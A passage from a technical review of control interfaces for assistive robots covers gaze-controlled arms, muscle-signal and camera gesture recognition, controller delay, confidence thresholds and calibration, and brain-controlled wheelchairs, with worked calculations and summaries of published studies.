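Two participants weren't sure whether the arm would stop if they looked away, and another was afraid of starting the wrong action by looking at the wrong object. One person also complained that the emergency stop was too far from the participant.

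### Watching the arm while commanding it

Once the arm is moving, the user needs to watch the gripper to notice mistakes, but the system may treat these eye movements as new commands.

*Control Methodology Impact on User Cognitive Workload in Gaze-Controlled Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of steering a robot arm by gaze. Seven people with no stated impairment used the arm to move a wooden block while watching it on three camera views. In one mode, they looked at where the arm should go. In the other, gaze worked like a joystick, and looking further from the centre of a view moved the arm faster in that direction.

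Participants took an average of 151 seconds when they looked at the destination and 215 seconds in the joystick mode, or 30% less time in the first mode. However, the first average excludes one participant who failed in that mode, while the second includes that person's 423 seconds. Among the six who succeeded in both modes, the averages were 151 and 181 seconds, a difference of 16%. Participants also found the joystick mode much more mentally demanding, although everyone completed the task with it.

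Users had to blink five times within 1.2 seconds to open or close the gripper. People are unlikely to do this by accident, but the blinking interrupts their view just as the gripper is about to close.

In Wang and colleagues' manual mode, gaze within a central area of the user's view does not move the arm. Looking outside that area moves the arm 2 centimetres in the direction of the look, and closing one eye moves it forwards or backwards. A synthetic voice announces each direction because the user may not be looking at the gripper. Moving in small steps is slow, but it limits how far a mistaken look can move the arm.

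Another solution is to put the controls on the robot. *Diegetic Graphical User Interfaces and Intuitive Control of Assistive Robots via Eye-gaze* (Nunez Sardinha, 2024) describes a system that needs neither a screen nor eye gestures. *Empowering Independence* (2025), a summary by Pupil Labs, which made the eye tracker, reports that the researchers later compared three interfaces for a Jaco arm, which is designed for wheelchair users. The 33 participants were able-bodied, but the researchers restricted their head movements to simulate tetraplegia.

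One interface had buttons on a separate panel, the second had buttons next to the gripper, and the third had no buttons and moved the arm in the direction of the user's gaze. Participants worked more precisely with visible buttons than without. Buttons next to the gripper required fewer eye movements because people could command the arm without looking away from it. Participants rated the usability of all three interfaces similarly, although those with glasses or impaired vision had more difficulty. Placing controls next to the gripper may make accidental commands more likely, because careful users look there most.

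Stopping the arm is harder if it keeps moving between commands. A student project at the University of Twente, *Design of an Eye-Gaze Interface for Controlling an Assistive Robot Arm* (2024), aimed to help one client drink independently, using an arm that moves along one axis until the user stops it. At 10 centimetres a second, an arm would travel 5 centimetres during a half-second dwell on a stop button, and further while the user noticed the problem and found the button.

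A sideways glance stops the hand exoskeleton, but it would be a poor stop signal for the robot arm because users also look sideways to choose objects. Stopping the arm whenever the user looks away would be more intuitive, but the arm would also stop each time the tracker lost their gaze. A separate signal, such as a sound or a chin switch, would let the user stop the arm while still watching it.

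### Users who already point with their eyes

Many gaze studies test only healthy people. *Eye-gaze control of a wheelchair mounted 6DOF assistive robot* reports that all ten participants completed every task, but none had a disability. *Eye Gaze Controlled Robotic Arm for Persons with SSMI* (Sharma, Murthy and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, involved students in Chennai who had severe speech and motor impairment (SSMI). The students used wheelchairs and communicated by pointing at a printed board, many with their eyes. Only one had ever handled a physical object themselves.

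In one test, a tablet showed live video of a small robot arm with green boxes around the objects it could pick up. Looking at a box for half a second made the arm pick up the object, and looking at a second box made the arm drop it. Nine students and nine able-bodied people each moved two objects, on average in under 15 seconds. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but a test with groups this small could easily miss a real difference.

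The next test required more control. Six students used four on-screen arrows to steer a pen to a random target. All of them succeeded, and in the second session they did so within a minute. The able-bodied participants were faster.

These tests used a commercial eye tracker. Sharma and colleagues also developed a cheaper version that uses an ordinary webcam. Its underlying software has an error of about 6 degrees, or 5 centimetres on a screen half a metre away, so they divided the screen into nine large areas. In a separate test of this version, students took an average of 3.28 seconds to select a highlighted area. Confirming each selection at that speed would add about half a minute to a task of ten selections. Steering the arm to a target with the webcam took nearly two and a half minutes on average.

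Sharma and colleagues do not report how often students selected something by accident. They mention that similar users in an earlier study had involuntary eye movements and could not hold their gaze equally well on all parts of a screen. For such users, a longer dwell may cause more failed selections, as in the unsteady-gaze example.

### Keeping the arm away from the user's hands

Users with severe speech and motor impairment (SSMI) may rest their hands on the table near the robot arm, and a spasm can move a hand into its path. The user may be unable to pull the hand away. *Gaze Controlled Safe HRI for Users with SSMI* (Sharma and Biswas, 2021) describes software designed to reduce this risk by detecting the user's hand and keeping the robot arm at a distance from it.

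*Comparing Two Safe Distance Maintenance Algorithms for a Gaze-Controlled HRI* (Sharma, Murthy and Biswas, 2022) tested two ways to keep a robot arm a safe distance from a person's hand. Both use a camera to detect the hand. The simpler algorithm plans a path around it using circular arcs. The second models the path as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions, and calculates which movement from each position leads to the best overall route. It also records where the hand has been, because a hand that moves with spasms often returns to the same place. In simulations, the second algorithm kept a safe distance with significantly shorter paths than the first.

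Six people with SSMI and seven able-bodied students then used the system to pick up and place objects. The tip of the arm was on average 25 centimetres from their palms and never came closer than 13 centimetres.

Fingers extend several centimetres beyond the palm, so the smallest gap between the arm and a fingertip may have been much less than 13 centimetres. A sudden spasm could also close the gap before the arm reacts. If a hand jerked towards the arm at a metre a second, the camera would have to detect the movement and the arm would have to stop within 0.13 seconds, the time the hand would take to cover 13 centimetres. A system like this would be safer with an arm too light and slow to injure a hand it fails to avoid.

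## Gestures read from muscles and from video

Someone who steers a robot arm by gaze also needs their eyes to watch it. A person who can still tense a forearm or lift an arm can give commands that way and keep looking at the robot. Sensors on the skin or a camera record the movement, and software matches it to one of a few gestures, each with its own command. Gesture control has its own version of the Midas touch problem, because people use the same muscles for other things, and the software can misclassify typing a message or scratching one's nose as a command.

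Muscle signals have been used longest in powered arm prostheses, where researchers have also measured most directly how much delay a user can handle.

### From a tensed muscle to a moving hand

The simplest powered hands have two EMG electrodes. Tensing one forearm muscle opens the hand, and tensing the opposite muscle closes it. This leaves few signals for anything else, such as turning the wrist or choosing a grip.

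Pattern recognition allows more commands. The user wears several electrodes around the forearm and makes each gesture a few times during calibration. For every window of signal, the software calculates features such as the average strength at each electrode and how often the signal crosses zero. A classifier picks the gesture whose calibration features are most similar, with "rest" as one of the options. *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition* describes a common arrangement, in which the software makes a new decision every 50 milliseconds from the latest 200 milliseconds of signal.

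EMG fluctuates rapidly even when the muscle is working steadily, so a longer window makes these decisions more accurate by averaging out more of the fluctuations. If the fluctuations are roughly independent from one moment to the next, the random error in the estimated strength shrinks with the square root of the window's length, so a window four times as long halves the error.

The cost is delay. Suppose the classifier switches to a new gesture once the gesture fills half of the window, and the software then takes a majority vote of the last *n* decisions. The average delay is

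delay = T/2 + n × s/2 + c

where T is the length of the window, s is the time between decisions and c is the computing time. Without a vote, n is 1. The table leaves out the computing time.

| Window | New decision every | Vote | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50 ms | none | 75 ms |
| 200 ms | 50 ms | none | 125 ms |
| 200 ms | 50 ms | majority of five | 225 ms |
| 400 ms | 200 ms | none | 300 ms |

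Lengthening the window from 50 to 200 milliseconds halves the random error and adds 75 milliseconds of delay. Halving the error again takes an 800-millisecond window, which adds another 300 milliseconds of delay.

The formula is only a guide, since a strong contraction can tip the decision before it fills half of the window. *Arduino-Based Myoelectric Control* describes a system that averaged the signal over 760 milliseconds, yet its simplest control scheme responded in 224. (The clock started only when the averaged signal reached 5% of the user's maximum, so the full delay was somewhat longer.)

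The last row of the table uses the settings from *Deep learning–driven fine-resolution finger movement recognition from surface EMG signals*, which used a 400-millisecond window because slower and more complex finger gestures are hard to tell apart in a shorter one. That study used only recordings, where delay does no harm. A hand with the same settings would respond about a third of a second late.

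### How much delay is too much

In the early 2000s, prosthesis researchers disagreed about how much controller delay is acceptable. In *The Effect of Controller Delay on Box and Block Test Performance*, Farrell, Weir and Heckathorne (2005) mention another group's view that users don't perceive delays of up to 300 milliseconds and that such delays are acceptable. Farrell, Weir and Heckathorne thought it better to measure performance, and set out to find the longest delay that doesn't make people significantly worse at a standard test of moving small blocks.

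Farrell and Weir (2007), in *The Optimal Controller Delay for Myoelectric Prostheses*, put the best compromise between accuracy and responsiveness at a controller delay of 100 to 125 milliseconds for 90% of people, according to a summary in *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance* (Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues, 2021). In *Analysis Window Induced Controller Delay for Multifunctional Prostheses* (2008), Farrell and Weir wanted the whole delay, from the user's change of intention to the controller's new output, to stay under 100 milliseconds, and complained that many researchers designed controllers with little regard for delay.

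Their experiments varied delay separately from accuracy, but the two change together in a real decoder. Smith, Hargrove and colleagues (2011), in *Determining the Optimal Window Length for Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control*, therefore had 13 able-bodied people operate a virtual arm with classifiers that used windows of 50 to 550 milliseconds. Participants had to move the arm into a series of postures shown on a screen.

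Longer windows reduced classification errors, which helped people perform better, but the added delay made them perform worse. The best windows were 150 to 250 milliseconds long. This result is close to Farrell and Weir's limit, because a window adds an average delay of about half its length, here 75 to 125 milliseconds, plus a short wait for the next decision.

A system can also use windows of different lengths. For people with partial-hand amputations, Earley and colleagues built a classifier that switches between long and short windows to stay both accurate and fast. Nassour and colleagues' soft glove similarly triggered a grasp early and then checked a longer stretch of signal.

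### Delays that people can't quite notice

Kim, Yoshimura and Koike (2020), in *Investigation of Delayed Response during Real-Time Cursor Control Using Electroencephalography*, tested whether people notice a delay, which is a separate question from whether it slows them down. Six participants moved a pointer on a screen by bending their wrist. A motion-capture system tracked the wrist, and EEG served only to record how the brain responded. In each trial the computer delayed the pointer by between 0 and 200 milliseconds. Participants then answered whether they had noticed a delay, with "I don't know" as an option. Each person did 700 trials.

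Five of the six people were most often unsure when the delay was between 40 and 100 milliseconds. With longer delays, they became more confident that the pointer was late. The sixth gave the unsure answer about equally often at every delay.

Kim and colleagues think the short delays may be more troublesome for a BCI than the long ones. Users can allow for a lag they clearly see. If they can't tell there is a lag, they may only feel that the control is poor, and might then change what they are doing even though the decoder had read their signals correctly.

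Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on Fitts' law, a formula that uses a target's distance and size to predict how long people take to reach it. With a term for delay added, the formula explained 93.5% of the variation in performance, which suggests that people slow down steadily as the delay grows. On this evidence, any delay slows users down, even one too short for them to identify.

The claim that users don't perceive a 300-millisecond delay is hard to reconcile with these results, but the tasks were different. Users can easily see a pointer trailing behind their moving wrist, whereas a prosthetic hand takes a moment to start moving anyway, which may hide part of the delay.

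### What goes wrong in people's own prostheses

Chadwell and colleagues studied 20 people who used the prosthetic hands their clinics had prescribed. All of the hands could only open and close. Participants picked up a cylinder, turned it on its side and put it into a tube, ten times each. To measure delay, the researchers fed an artificial signal into the electrodes and timed how soon the hand moved. This method worked for 14 of the prostheses.

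People whose hands responded more slowly tended to do better on several measures, including the time taken for the task, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The people with slower hands also spent less time watching the hand while they moved the cylinder.

This doesn't mean that adding delay would help. The hands took an average of 109 to 116 milliseconds to start moving from most positions, close to Farrell and Weir's optimum, and typically differed from each other by less than 20 milliseconds. The study therefore provides little evidence about delays of 300 or 500 milliseconds. It also tested many correlations on few people, so some would appear significant by chance. Chadwell and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a slower response filters out brief unwanted signals.

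The evidence that unwanted movements were a problem was much clearer. When participants raised or lowered their arm without trying to use the prosthetic hand, it opened or closed by itself in 56 of 480 arm movements (11.7%). With the electrodes bandaged firmly to the skin in the best position, this happened in only 11 of 480 (2.3%). Most of the false activations therefore happened because the socket, the cup that holds the prosthesis on the arm, let the electrodes shift or lift off the skin, which better decoding software would not fix.

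People whose hands moved unexpectedly took longer over the task and failed more often. Two participants succeeded in no more than about a third of their attempts, because the hand kept opening while they were turning the cylinder. Missed and wrong commands were also more common with the participants' own sockets, with which people gave the right response in time in 693 of 800 trials, compared with 769 of 800 with the bandaged electrodes. One person couldn't close the hand with the arm lowered unless they pressed the socket against their arm with the other hand.

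A fully closed hand took an average of 240 milliseconds to start opening, about twice as long as from any other position, because of friction and slack in the mechanism. A hand that has gripped something it shouldn't have is in this position, so the delay would slow its release.

Oddly, people whose prosthetic hands closed unexpectedly more often also wore them more. How well someone controlled the prosthesis had little to do with how much they used it, and Chadwell and colleagues suggest that appearance may be one of the other reasons people wear one.

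*The role of feed-forward and feedback processes for closed-loop prosthesis control* (Saunders and Vijayakumar, 2011) helps to explain why unpredictability is so disruptive. In the experiment, healthy people were fitted with a robotic hand that responded to finger pressure. When the hand responded promptly, they could adjust their grip to a light or a heavy beaker even in the dark and with no useful sense of touch, because they knew what the hand would do. When the researchers added random delays of up to 1.5 seconds, people did significantly worse if they couldn't see the hand or couldn't feel its grip through vibrating motors on the forearm, and they did best when they could do both.

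A user with a spinal cord injury may have no feeling in the limb that an exoskeleton moves, and so must rely on sight to tell when it moves. That person may find a device that always responds after 200 milliseconds easier to live with than one that sometimes takes 100 and sometimes 500. Majority votes and rules that require several windows to agree make delays vary in this way, because a single misread window can prolong the wait.

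An unexpected movement is more dangerous in a prosthetic leg than in a prosthetic hand. But the systematic review *EMG-driven control in lower limb prostheses* found only limited evidence on safety, probably because most of the systems were still prototypes. A few studies have specifically examined control faults that could make the wearer stumble or fall.

### Ignoring uncertain gestures

A classifier usually gives each decision a confidence score, and ignoring decisions with low scores is a simple way to reduce false activations. Robertson tested this live in *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* with 24 able-bodied people, who used forearm gestures to move a cursor into targets and hold it there for a second. Each person tried the system with no confidence threshold and with seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80.

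Every threshold worked better than having no threshold, and those between 0.60 and 0.75 gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. At 0.80 the cursor took a more direct path, but many participants found it sluggish or couldn't get it to start, because the software was discarding more correct decisions.

Robertson's participants were trying to move the cursor the whole time. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were busy with other tasks. Twenty people aged 20 to 31 wore an armband with eight EMG sensors while they walked on a treadmill, wrote, typed, used their phones and drove in a simulator. The software could recognise four command gestures (hand open, hand closed, wrist bent inwards and wrist bent back) as well as rest.

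In every activity except walking, the classifier detected a command more often than rest, so a robot connected to it would have been moving most of the time. Confidence thresholds were only slightly better than discarding decisions at random. A hand closing around a pen resembles the "hand closed" command, so the classifier can assign that command high confidence.

### Waking the system with a finger snap

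Eddy and colleagues borrowed a solution from voice assistants, which ignore speech until they detect a phrase such as "Hey Siri". Their system ignored gestures until the wearer snapped their fingers. A second snap turned gesture control off again, and a sound confirmed each change.

A snap is easier to distinguish from everyday movement because its signal changes over time in a characteristic way. During calibration, each person snapped 20 times. Every 50 milliseconds, the software compared the latest second of signal with these examples, stretching or compressing parts of it to allow for faster and slower snaps. It then took a majority vote of five comparisons, which took 250 milliseconds in total. Participants also imitated everyday activities for a minute, and the researchers set the threshold to the most sensitive value that produced no false detections in that minute.

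Participants then carried on with the activities and stopped every 30 seconds for one of two tasks. They either steered a ball-shaped robot around a small course or silenced an alarm by bending the wrist back. Both tasks began and ended with a snap.

| | Steering the robot | Silencing the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful snaps per person | 40 | 40 |
| Snaps recognised | 81.1% | 75.1% |
| Missed snaps per person (calculated) | about 9 | about 13 |

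Recognition was significantly worse in the alarm task, perhaps because people were distracted. They often kept driving or walking while they snapped.

The system ignored over 99.9% of the signal that didn't contain a snap, but 20 minutes of activity contain 24,000 comparisons, so an error in 0.1% of them would still mean 24 false wake-ups. The actual count is more convincing, since 18 of the 20 people had no false wake-ups or switch-offs. One person had seven, probably because of a badly set threshold, and the researchers left this person out of their main results. With everyone included, there were at least eight in less than seven hours of activity, or a little over one an hour. This is similar to the 1.74 false clicks an hour that Candrea and colleagues achieved with electrodes on the brain.

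The researchers also excluded a participant who reported severe muscle fatigue and whose snaps the system missed 141 times. Healthy people would rarely snap their fingers 80 times in an hour and a half, so the experiment partly caused the fatigue. But many users of assistive robots have muscles that tire quickly, and this participant may be a better guide to their experience than the other 19.

Eddy and colleagues didn't measure how long the snaps took, but each attempt would take roughly 1.25 seconds, counting the one second of signal and the vote. Since each use needs two successful snaps and some attempts fail, the snaps would take just over three seconds. That is a short delay before using a robot arm for ten minutes but a long one for silencing an alarm. Participants mostly didn't mind and agreed that missed snaps were better than false ones, although several misses in a row frustrated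 them.

If the system misses the snap at the end of a task, it stays awake, and if the wearer doesn't notice the missing sound, the next thing they type may move the robot. Eddy and colleagues mention that a system could also go back to sleep after inactivity. That seems safer as a backup, provided only movements that make sense as commands count as activity.

People with paralysed fingers can't snap them, but the study also tested seven other gestures on recordings, including a double tap with the middle finger and a roll of the wrist. Most performed about equally well. The gesture had to have a distinctive sequence. The classifier couldn't separate a held bend of the wrist from daily activities, but it could recognise the same bend as a quick flick. Nobody in the study had a disability, so it remains unclear how consistently someone with weak or spastic muscles could repeat such a sequence.

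### A drone that needs more certainty to come closer

Reading gestures with a camera avoids the problem of electrodes that slip. *A Computer-Vision Approach to Accessible Robot Control* (Majd, Asadi and Kalliovaara, 2026) describes software for controlling a small commercial drone, the DJI Robomaster TT, by gestures, intended for users with limited mobility or speech. The drone requires more confidence for a risky command than for a harmless one. Although a drone isn't an assistive robot in the usual sense, the same rule would suit one.

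For each video frame, the software locates points on the body and measures their positions relative to the hips. It divides these measurements by the length of the torso, so that a tall person close to the camera produces the same numbers as a short person further away. A neural network then chooses between seven gestures: up, down, left, right, forward, backward and stop. For most directions, the drone acts if the network's confidence is above 75%, but "forward", which brings it towards the user, requires 99%. Each directional command moves the drone a set distance, such as 20 centimetres, and "stop" makes it hover.

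A simple calculation shows what these thresholds imply. If *p* is the probability that the software has read the gesture correctly, acting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × harm of a wrong command < p × harm of a missed command

The threshold is therefore

p = wrong / (wrong + missed)

where the two words stand for the two harms. A threshold of 75% makes sense if a wrong movement is three times as bad as a missed one. A threshold of 99% treats it as 99 times as bad, which is reasonable for a machine with propellers approaching someone who can't move away. For "stop" the balance is reversed. If missing a stop command is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, the drone should stop whenever the probability reaches 10%. Majd and colleagues don't give a threshold for "stop".

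A robot arm could use the same principle and require more confidence before moving towards the face than before moving away from it, or before tilting a full cup than before setting it down.

Majd and colleagues write that the drone's two thresholds drastically reduce false positives, but they report no false activation rate with or without the thresholds, so whether they work is unknown. They also report no trial with disabled users. The title and abstract describe control by hand gestures and finger poses, but the software tracks the nose, shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. The user must therefore hold their arms in different positions, which many people who can't use a joystick can't do either. A table or blanket may also hide a wheelchair user's hips from the camera.

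### Waiting for fifteen frames

The drone's software classifies each frame separately, and the paper mentions no rule that several frames must agree. Such a rule would help when an arm on its way down passes briefly through the position for another command, a problem that Majd and colleagues describe.

If the software required 15 matching frames in a row from a camera that records 30 frames a second, the delay would be about half a second. A user's arm that takes a second to drop from one position to another would rarely match a wrong gesture for that long.

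The minimum delay is half a second. If the software recognises the gesture in 90% of frames and the misses are independent, the formula for the walking exoskeleton gives an average delay of 1.3 seconds. At 80%, the average is 4.6 seconds. A computer that can process only ten frames a second takes one and a half seconds to process the same 15 frames, so it would be safer for designers to specify the rule in seconds. As with the exoskeleton, "stop" should take effect without this delay.

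In *Novel approach for electromyography-controlled prostheses based on facial action*, nine people controlled a prosthesis with their facial muscles, using four expressions to take it through the steps of drinking water. They had to hold each expression for 1.5 seconds (45 video frames) before the prosthesis moved, so each drink would include at least six seconds of holding an expression. The prosthesis then kept its position until the next command, so users could relax their faces without dropping the cup. The system recognised 95.4% of the expressions on average. If errors were independent, all four steps would go right in about 83% of attempts.

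### Why a score of 99% need not mean 1% errors

The drone's thresholds make sense only if 99% confidence means the software is right 99 times out of 100. Engineers call such a classifier calibrated. Many neural networks are not calibrated, and these are usually too confident.

The score comes from a calculation inside the network. It gives every gesture a raw number and converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. With two gestures, the confidence in the leading one is

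confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

where the gap is the difference between the raw numbers and T is normally 1. A gap of 4.6 produces a confidence of 99%. But training rewards the network for making the gap as wide as possible on examples it has already seen, and nothing guarantees that new examples with the same gap are right 99% of the time.

To correct this, engineers can adjust T until the network's confidence matches, as closely as possible, how often it is right on examples it wasn't trained on. With the same gap of 4.6, the confidence is 91% if T is 2 and 82% if T is 3. The network still chooses the same gesture, so it makes just as many mistakes.

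Gaus and colleagues, whose device for people with tremor appeared in the section on NeuroCommitSSM, measured how much a network's confidence can need correcting. In recordings of 32 people working in a kitchen, their network used two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data to predict which of 21 actions would come next. It was right 40% of the time. The researchers grouped predictions with similar confidence scores and compared each group's average score with the share that were correct. The average difference was 40 percentage points. Since the network was overconfident, its average confidence must have been about 80%, twice its accuracy.

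Adjusting T reduced the difference to 7 points. Another method, which fits a rising curve from the network's score to its actual accuracy, reduced it to 4.

In a simulation that replayed the recordings, Gaus and colleagues let the device act only when the confidence was at least 50%. Of its actions, 62% were correct with the original scores and 80% with calibrated scores. Gaus and colleagues call this a 47% relative improvement in precision, but 47% is the drop in the share of wrong actions, from 38% to 20%. Part of the gain came from the device acting less than half as often, because calibration lowered the scores and so made the same threshold stricter. A designer could have achieved some of it by raising the threshold on the original scores. With calibrated scores, though, the designer knows what a threshold means before trying it out on someone.

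Even then, a threshold of 99% is hard to verify. Gaus and colleagues show that if the calibration error above the threshold is at most ε, the share of correct actions is at least the threshold minus ε. With an error of 4 percentage points, a 99% threshold guarantees only that 95% of actions are correct, so up to one command in 20 could be wrong. The 4 points are also an average over all scores, so the error above the threshold could be larger. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of "Forward" commands are wrong, someone would have to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes.

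Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable either. Robertson's best threshold range was 0.60 to 0.75, but earlier work on another common type of classifier found the best threshold to be 0.97 for able-bodied people and 0.90 for amputees. In systems that turn brain activity into text, confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, according to *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text*.

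Calibration also can't help with movements that aren't gestures. The drone's seven options don't include "none of these", so when a person scratches their nose, the percentages still add up to 100 and one command gets the highest score. A score of 99% then means only that the movement looks much more like "Forward" than like the other six. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to film people who aren't giving commands, as Eddy and colleagues did with muscle signals.

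### Tremor, spasm and weak movement

Gesture classifiers are trained mostly on able-bodied people. Gaus and colleagues point out that the people in their kitchen recordings move smoothly, while the intended users have tremor or ataxia (poor coordination caused by damage to the nervous system). Confidence scores calibrated on smooth movement may not be accurate for these users. The device might classify a tremor as the start of a reach with high confidence and push on an arm the user didn't mean to move, which could throw the user off balance.

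Common ways of making training data more varied don't solve this. Majd and colleagues added copies of their images, rotated by up to 15 degrees and enlarged or shrunk by up to 10%. This prepares the software for a tilted camera but not for someone who can raise their arm only halfway. Dividing by torso length doesn't help either, because it corrects for a person's size but not for how far they can move. The software would mostly miss such a user's commands, or choose the wrong command if half of one gesture resembles another.

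Requiring several frames to agree can make matters worse. At 30 frames per second, a hand that trembles five times a second completes a cycle every six frames. If it leaves the correct position once in each cycle, it will never hold a gesture for 15 frames in a row, though a rule that accepts ten matching frames out of 15 could still work. A spasm can cause the opposite error by holding an arm in one position for seconds, long enough to satisfy either rule, and the software may classify that position with high confidence.

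*Characterization of Forearm Muscle Activation in Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy via High-Density Electromyography* mapped forearm muscle activity in people with this muscle-wasting disease as they made seven gestures, each separately and at a comfortable strength. The researchers warn that daily activities combine several gestures at once, which would blur the patterns, so the results need further testing before anyone uses them to control a device.

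The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on the user's own movements, as EMG systems already do. The recordings should also include what the user does when not giving commands. Eddy and colleagues needed only a minute of such activity to set a threshold that worked for most healthy people. A minute is unlikely to include a spasm, or the slower and weaker gestures someone makes at the end of a tiring day. A user with spasms might need hours of recordings spread over several days, and the threshold would have to change as their condition changes.

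## Brain-controlled wheelchairs

A powered wheelchair keeps carrying its user while the decoder works out what they want, so the longer the delay, the farther they travel before the chair responds.

Nearly all brain-controlled wheelchairs so far have used EEG. Many rely on motor imagery because it leaves the user's eyes free to watch the path. In *Motor-Imagery EEG-Based BCIs in Wheelchair Movement and Control*, Palumbo, Gramigna and colleagues (2021) found only 16 studies since 2010 that had tested motor imagery on a real wheelchair or a prototype.

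### How delay becomes distance

After the user decides to stop, the chair travels

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes engage, and the second is the braking distance. The table assumes the chair slows by 1 metre per second every second.

| Speed | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
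| 0.3 m/s | 0.5 s | 15 cm | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.3 m/s | 2 s | 60 cm | 5 cm | 65 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 50 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2 s | 2 m | 50 cm | 2.5 m |

*Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface* mentions EEG wheelchairs with delays of several seconds. At 1 metre a second, a slow walking pace, even a two-second delay could carry someone off a pavement and into the road. The same delay would take the chair two metres past a doorway before it began to turn.

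The simplest way to limit the danger from delay is to slow the chair. At 0.2 metres a second, it travels only about 40 centimetres during a two-second delay, but takes 50 seconds to cross a ten-metre room.

### Adding up the evidence

The walking exoskeleton in Toledo needed several windows in a row to agree. Wheelchair software can use evidence accumulation instead, which adds each new decoder output to a sum in which older outputs gradually fade:

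D(t) = a × D(t−1) + (1 − a) × y(t)

Here y(t) is the latest output, say +1 for left and −1 for right, and *a* sets how slowly old outputs fade. Suppose D starts at 0, and the chair turns left when D reaches 0.5 and right when it reaches −0.5.

If *a* is 0.9, seven "left" outputs in a row bring D to 0.52, and the chair turns. A single "right" output only partly reverses the progress. After six "left" outputs D is 0.47, one "right" lowers it to 0.32, and three more "left" outputs make the chair turn. A rule that required seven in a row would restart the count from zero after the "right" output.

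A larger *a* prevents more false turns but delays intended ones. The table assumes ten outputs a second and errors that come in bursts averaging five outputs, as in the walking exoskeleton example.

| a | Agreeing outputs needed | Delay | Distance at 0.3 m/s | Error bursts that cause a false turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 s | 6 cm | 80% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 s | 12 cm | 51% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.7 s | 21 cm | 26% |
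| 0.95 | 14 | 1.4 s | 42 cm | 5% |

These delays apply when the decoder always reads the user's signals correctly. If only 80% of outputs are right, D climbs towards 0.6 instead of 1. With *a* at 0.95, its average value takes about 3.5 seconds to reach 0.5.

### Months of training in Bochum

In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) trained three men at a hospital in Bochum, Germany. The men imagined moving both hands to turn one way and both feet to turn the other. The software discarded decoder outputs with less than 55% confidence and accumulated the rest until they reached a threshold of 60% or 65%, depending on the person. If neither command came, the chair drove straight on, and the men had no mental command for stopping it.

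During training, the participants turned a steering wheel on a screen in the direction shown, and the wheelchair rotated by 45 degrees when they succeeded. Several days after training ended, they drove the wheelchair through a clinic room about 15 by 7 metres. They had to pass through a narrow gap beside some beds, turn round at the far end, come back through the gap and head for a doorway.

| | P1, aged 26 | P2, aged 59 | P3, aged 56 |
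|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 29 over five months | 11 over three months | 11 over two months |
| Accuracy, first session | 45% | 55% | 43% |
| Accuracy, last session | 95% | 66% | 74% |
| Time to give a command | 2.8–3.4 s | 4.9–8.7 s | 0.7–2.3 s |
| Distance in that time at 0.2 m/s | 56–68 cm | 1–1.7 m | 14–45 cm |
| Success in turning round | 100% | 20% | 67% |
| Success in reaching the doorway | 80% | 0% | 20% |

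(The first scores could fall below 50% because a trial also counted as a failure if the user ran out of time.)

P1 clearly learned to control the chair, but P2 did not improve. P3 reached 98% accuracy in his seventh session, when the researchers gave him a new decoder. A week later his accuracy dropped, apparently because the new decoder's feedback behaved differently, and he had only partly recovered when the training ended. Updating a decoder can therefore set the user back even if it fits the latest recordings better.

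Tonin and colleagues conclude that people need to learn to control the wheelchair, since P3 drove much better than P2 even though their accuracy was fairly similar. P3 also gave commands several times faster, which they see as part of what he learned. With only three participants, it's hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

The researchers couldn't count the false turns during the drive, because the men chose when to turn and there was no record of what they intended. But false turns were probably common, because a decoder with only two options tends to swing to one of them when a person imagines nothing. To drive straight, the men had to balance the two kinds of imagery, which takes a lot of concentration. P3 gave 19 commands per section of the route, compared with 11 for P1. About three quarters of P3's commands were to the right, although the best route needed 42% to the left. Some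 of his commands presumably corrected earlier mistakes.

### What the obstacle avoidance did

The wheelchair had a depth camera and a laser scanner in front. Its software reduced the speed as the nearest obstacle came closer:

speed = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(d − 0.2)/0.8))

where *d* is the distance in metres. The chair moved at 0.13 metres a second when the obstacle was a metre away and at 0.06 when it was half a metre away. It stopped at 20 centimetres.

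The software also steered away from obstacles. It treated a turn command as a target one metre away, at 45 degrees to the chair's direction, and combined the pull of that target with a push from each obstacle. Even an imprecisely timed command could therefore get the chair through a gap. P2 gave no command for 83% of the driving time, so the software did most of the driving.

To estimate how much the steering help contributed, Tonin and colleagues simulated drives with each man's accuracy and command times. Removing the help cut the share of the route's four waypoints reached from 97.5% to 82.5% for P1, from 52.5% to 22.5% for P2 and from 67.5% to 32.5% for P3. The simulated chair still slowed down for obstacles, so these figures don't show how many collisions the system prevented. The software couldn't do the task alone either, as the chair failed to complete the route when given random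 turn commands.

### Holding a command or switching it on

*Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways to drive a wheelchair forward and stop it. With continuous control, the chair moves for as long as the user imagines moving their right hand. To stop it, they do another mental task, such as repeatedly subtracting 13. With switch control, the user imagines the hand movement once to start and again to stop, and does the arithmetic in between.

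Fifteen able-bodied people did the calibration, and the ten with error rates below 30% went on to drive the wheelchair. The track was straight, with three stretches to cross quickly and two short zones where they had to keep the chair still for up to a minute.

| | Continuous | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to cross a two-metre stretch | 42 s | 15 s |
| Average time to stop after the signal | 2.6 s | 3.6 s |
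| Average time at a standstill in a stop zone | 34 s | 16 s |
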